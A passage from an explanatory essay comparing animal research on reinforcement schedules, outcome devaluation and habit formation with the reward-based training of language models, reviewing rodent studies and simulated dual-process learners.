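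Two recent studies also make the effect of schedules on devaluation look less reliable than the original 1983 experiment suggested. In one, *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained mice on ratio and interval schedules that required similar numbers of presses per reward. Before one test the mice could eat as much as they wanted of the sucrose they had worked for, and before the other, ordinary chow. Half had the sucrose first. Pressing fell from the first test to the second whichever food came first, and the training schedule did not affect the fall.

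The mice had probably learned during the first test that pressing no longer produced sucrose. An experimenter who always gave the sucrose before the second test could mistake the resulting drop in pressing for goal-directed behaviour. The study used mice, seven days of training and overfeeding, so it doesn't overturn the 1983 result from rats with a learned aversion. But it shows that a drop in pressing can have a cause other than the food's lower value.

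Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, used only interval schedules, with two levers that took turns and produced different foods. They varied both the average interval and the total number of rewards, with 12 rats in each of four groups:

| Average interval | About 470 rewards | About 1,400 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Goal-directed | No sign of goal-directed control |
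| 90 seconds | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

At 20 presses a minute, the elasticity of reward is 0.17 on the 15-second schedule and 0.03 on the 90-second schedule. The only habitual group was on the 15-second schedule, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a flatter feedback function promoted habit. It is uncertain whether that group was an exception, because the direct test for a difference in the devaluation effect between the two groups with their original reward totals fell short of significance (p = 0.09). The other three groups pressed in a goal-directed way, which is clearer evidence that an interval schedule doesn't always produce habit.

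Hu and colleagues hypothesize that frequent rewards speed up both kinds of learning, and that habit takes over once pressing has settled. They say this still needs testing.

The dispute affects how much animal research can add to the comparison with machines. If animals learn mainly from rate correlation, the slope of a machine's reward describes something that also affects animal learning. If contiguity or the rewarding of particular sequences matters more, a machine's reward could have the slope of an interval schedule without the effects that schedule has on animals. The arithmetic of the reward rule would still be correct, but it wouldn't support predictions about habits.

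### Choosing among many outputs

In most schedule experiments, a rat has one lever and can press it or do something else. A language model chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, which is closer to what psychologists call choice training. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson in which rats had two levers that produced different foods, both on one-minute interval schedules. These rats remained goal-directed even after extensive training, whereas rats that pressed one lever for one food and got the other food free developed habits.

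*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reproduces the effect of choice with 500 simulated agents. Because the two responses compete, each reaches a habit strength of only about 0.5, too weak to outweigh the lower value of one of the foods. Perez and Dickinson's theory explains the effect differently. An animal that switches between levers keeps experiencing periods with and without each response, so its response rates vary and it can still detect the correlation.

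Hu's experiment is in one respect even closer to training a language model, because the rats couldn't choose between the levers, which appeared in turn, as prompts do. The results are also hard to reconcile with the memory-based explanation. Perez and Dickinson's simulated animal remembers less than seven minutes, but in one of the groups that stayed goal-directed, each lever remained available for about 24 minutes. The simulated animal would need a much longer memory to compare the levers.

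Prompts also resemble signals, and signals can promote habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats with constant access to a lever were still goal-directed after 43 sessions on an FR 5 schedule for sucrose. Other rats working for the same sucrose quickly developed habits when lever insertion served as a cue. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which signals guided rats' choices between two levers, and pressing became a habit despite the choice.

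Animal research gives no clear prediction for a learner with many possible outputs and a separate signal for each task. It also mostly uses different foods for different responses, whereas a language model's training converts every result into the same kind of number. In an earlier two-lever study, rats stayed goal-directed only if the levers produced different foods. Hu's team found goal-directed pressing with a single food, but their levers had different intervals, which may have helped the rats tell the levers apart.

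### A reward that the model never receives

A rat tastes its food and can later learn that it makes the rat ill. In the usual training of a language model, the reward goes to the optimizer, the program that changes the model's weights, and the model receives only the prompt and the text so far. After training, the model can run for years without any reward being calculated.

Outcome devaluation has no direct equivalent in machine reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers finish training a model on mathematics problems and then change the verifier so that right answers earn −1. If they don't update the weights, the model answers exactly as before. This looks like a habit by the standards of the animal test, but it would happen under any reward design, so it can't be used to tell whether the training reward was ratio-like or interval-like.

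Simulated animals can pass the devaluation test if their designers give them a separate value for the food, which an ordinary policy network lacks. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, the experimenters change the value of eating a food from 1 to −1. In one version of the test they also switch off all further learning, so any immediate change in behaviour must come from the new value.

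Some machine learners receive a goal as input, as in hindsight experience replay, and users can tell a language model what they want. An experimenter could train models on different reward designs, tell them that a previously rewarded result is now unwanted, and compare how much their answers change. This test would be closer to devaluation, but it would also measure how well each model follows instructions.

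Past rewards can still affect a model that never receives them, because they change its weights. In Schulz's experiments, for example, models trained with contingent rewards learned their next task faster than yoked copies did. But outcome devaluation doesn't measure later learning.

### Habits in simulated learners

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that animals form habits simply by repeating actions. Their computational model directly strengthens recent actions instead of storing the value of their outcomes. It reproduces animals' insensitivity to devaluation and to changes in contingency, as well as the effect of ratio and interval schedules on how fast habits form.

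If habits came from repetition alone, animals should form them faster on ratio schedules, where they press more, but experiments find the opposite. To match these results, a model needs something else that differs between the schedules, such as a goal-directed process that is stronger when reward depends more on pressing. The simulations can show that repetition combined with such a process is sufficient to reproduce the results, but not that animals or trained neural networks work this way.

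*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner built from two recurrent networks. A control network chooses the actions and learns from reward. A default network learns only to copy the control network, and is restricted so that it stays simple. The control network is penalised for departing from the default, which makes long-practised behaviour harder to change.

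Following Miller's earlier simulations, they gave the learner a choice between "lever press", which half of the time gave a reward of 1, and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. After between 100 and 2,000 trials, they changed the rewards for another 750 trials and measured how often the learner still pressed. The table gives the average reward for each action. The last row was not part of their experiment.

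| Phase or test | Press | Leisure | Press minus leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Omission: only leisure can earn the large reward | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Their degradation test: the large reward stops | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Usual degradation test: the large reward comes on half of all trials, whatever the action | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The paper's main text describes degradation as giving reward whether or not the animal responds, but the methods describe a test in which the large reward stops, which psychologists call extinction. A basic policy gradient would get the same average signal from either test, because the difference between the actions is −0.1 in both. However, these networks receive their previous reward as an input, so free rewards could affect them in other ways.

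Longer initial training made pressing persist longer after the reward stopped, and removing the default network weakened this effect. A calculation with the penalty weight of 0.1 that Moskovitz and colleagues used shows why. If the default network presses on 99% of trials, the best pressing rate after the reward stops is about 97%. Under omission, where pressing reduces the return more, the best rate is about 20%. Both rates fall further as the default network copies the change.

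The penalty has the same form as the drift penalty in RLHF, but in RLHF the starting model normally stays fixed, while this default network keeps learning from the policy. The RLHF penalty therefore preserves the model's behaviour from before RLHF and doesn't turn newly rewarded behaviour into a habit.

In the simulated learner's initial training, every press had the same chance of reward, as on a ratio schedule. The learner became slow to change without an interval schedule, while the rats on FR 5 stayed goal-directed for 43 sessions. The two results don't directly conflict, because the rats' food was devalued, while the learner's reward ended. But they are a reason not to treat all persistence as the same kind of habit.

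Each of these models has a built-in mechanism that produces habits. Miller's model strengthens repeated actions, Moskovitz's has a network that copies past behaviour, and Yamada and Toda's always takes the shortest path through its responses. Moskovitz's networks had only five hidden units each in this task and chose between two actions. None of these simulations tests whether a large language model forms habits, or whether its reward design affects them.

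Writers on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, have proposed using ideas from operant conditioning to fine-tune language models. Repeating Schulz's second experiment with ratio-like and interval-like rewards would be a useful test.
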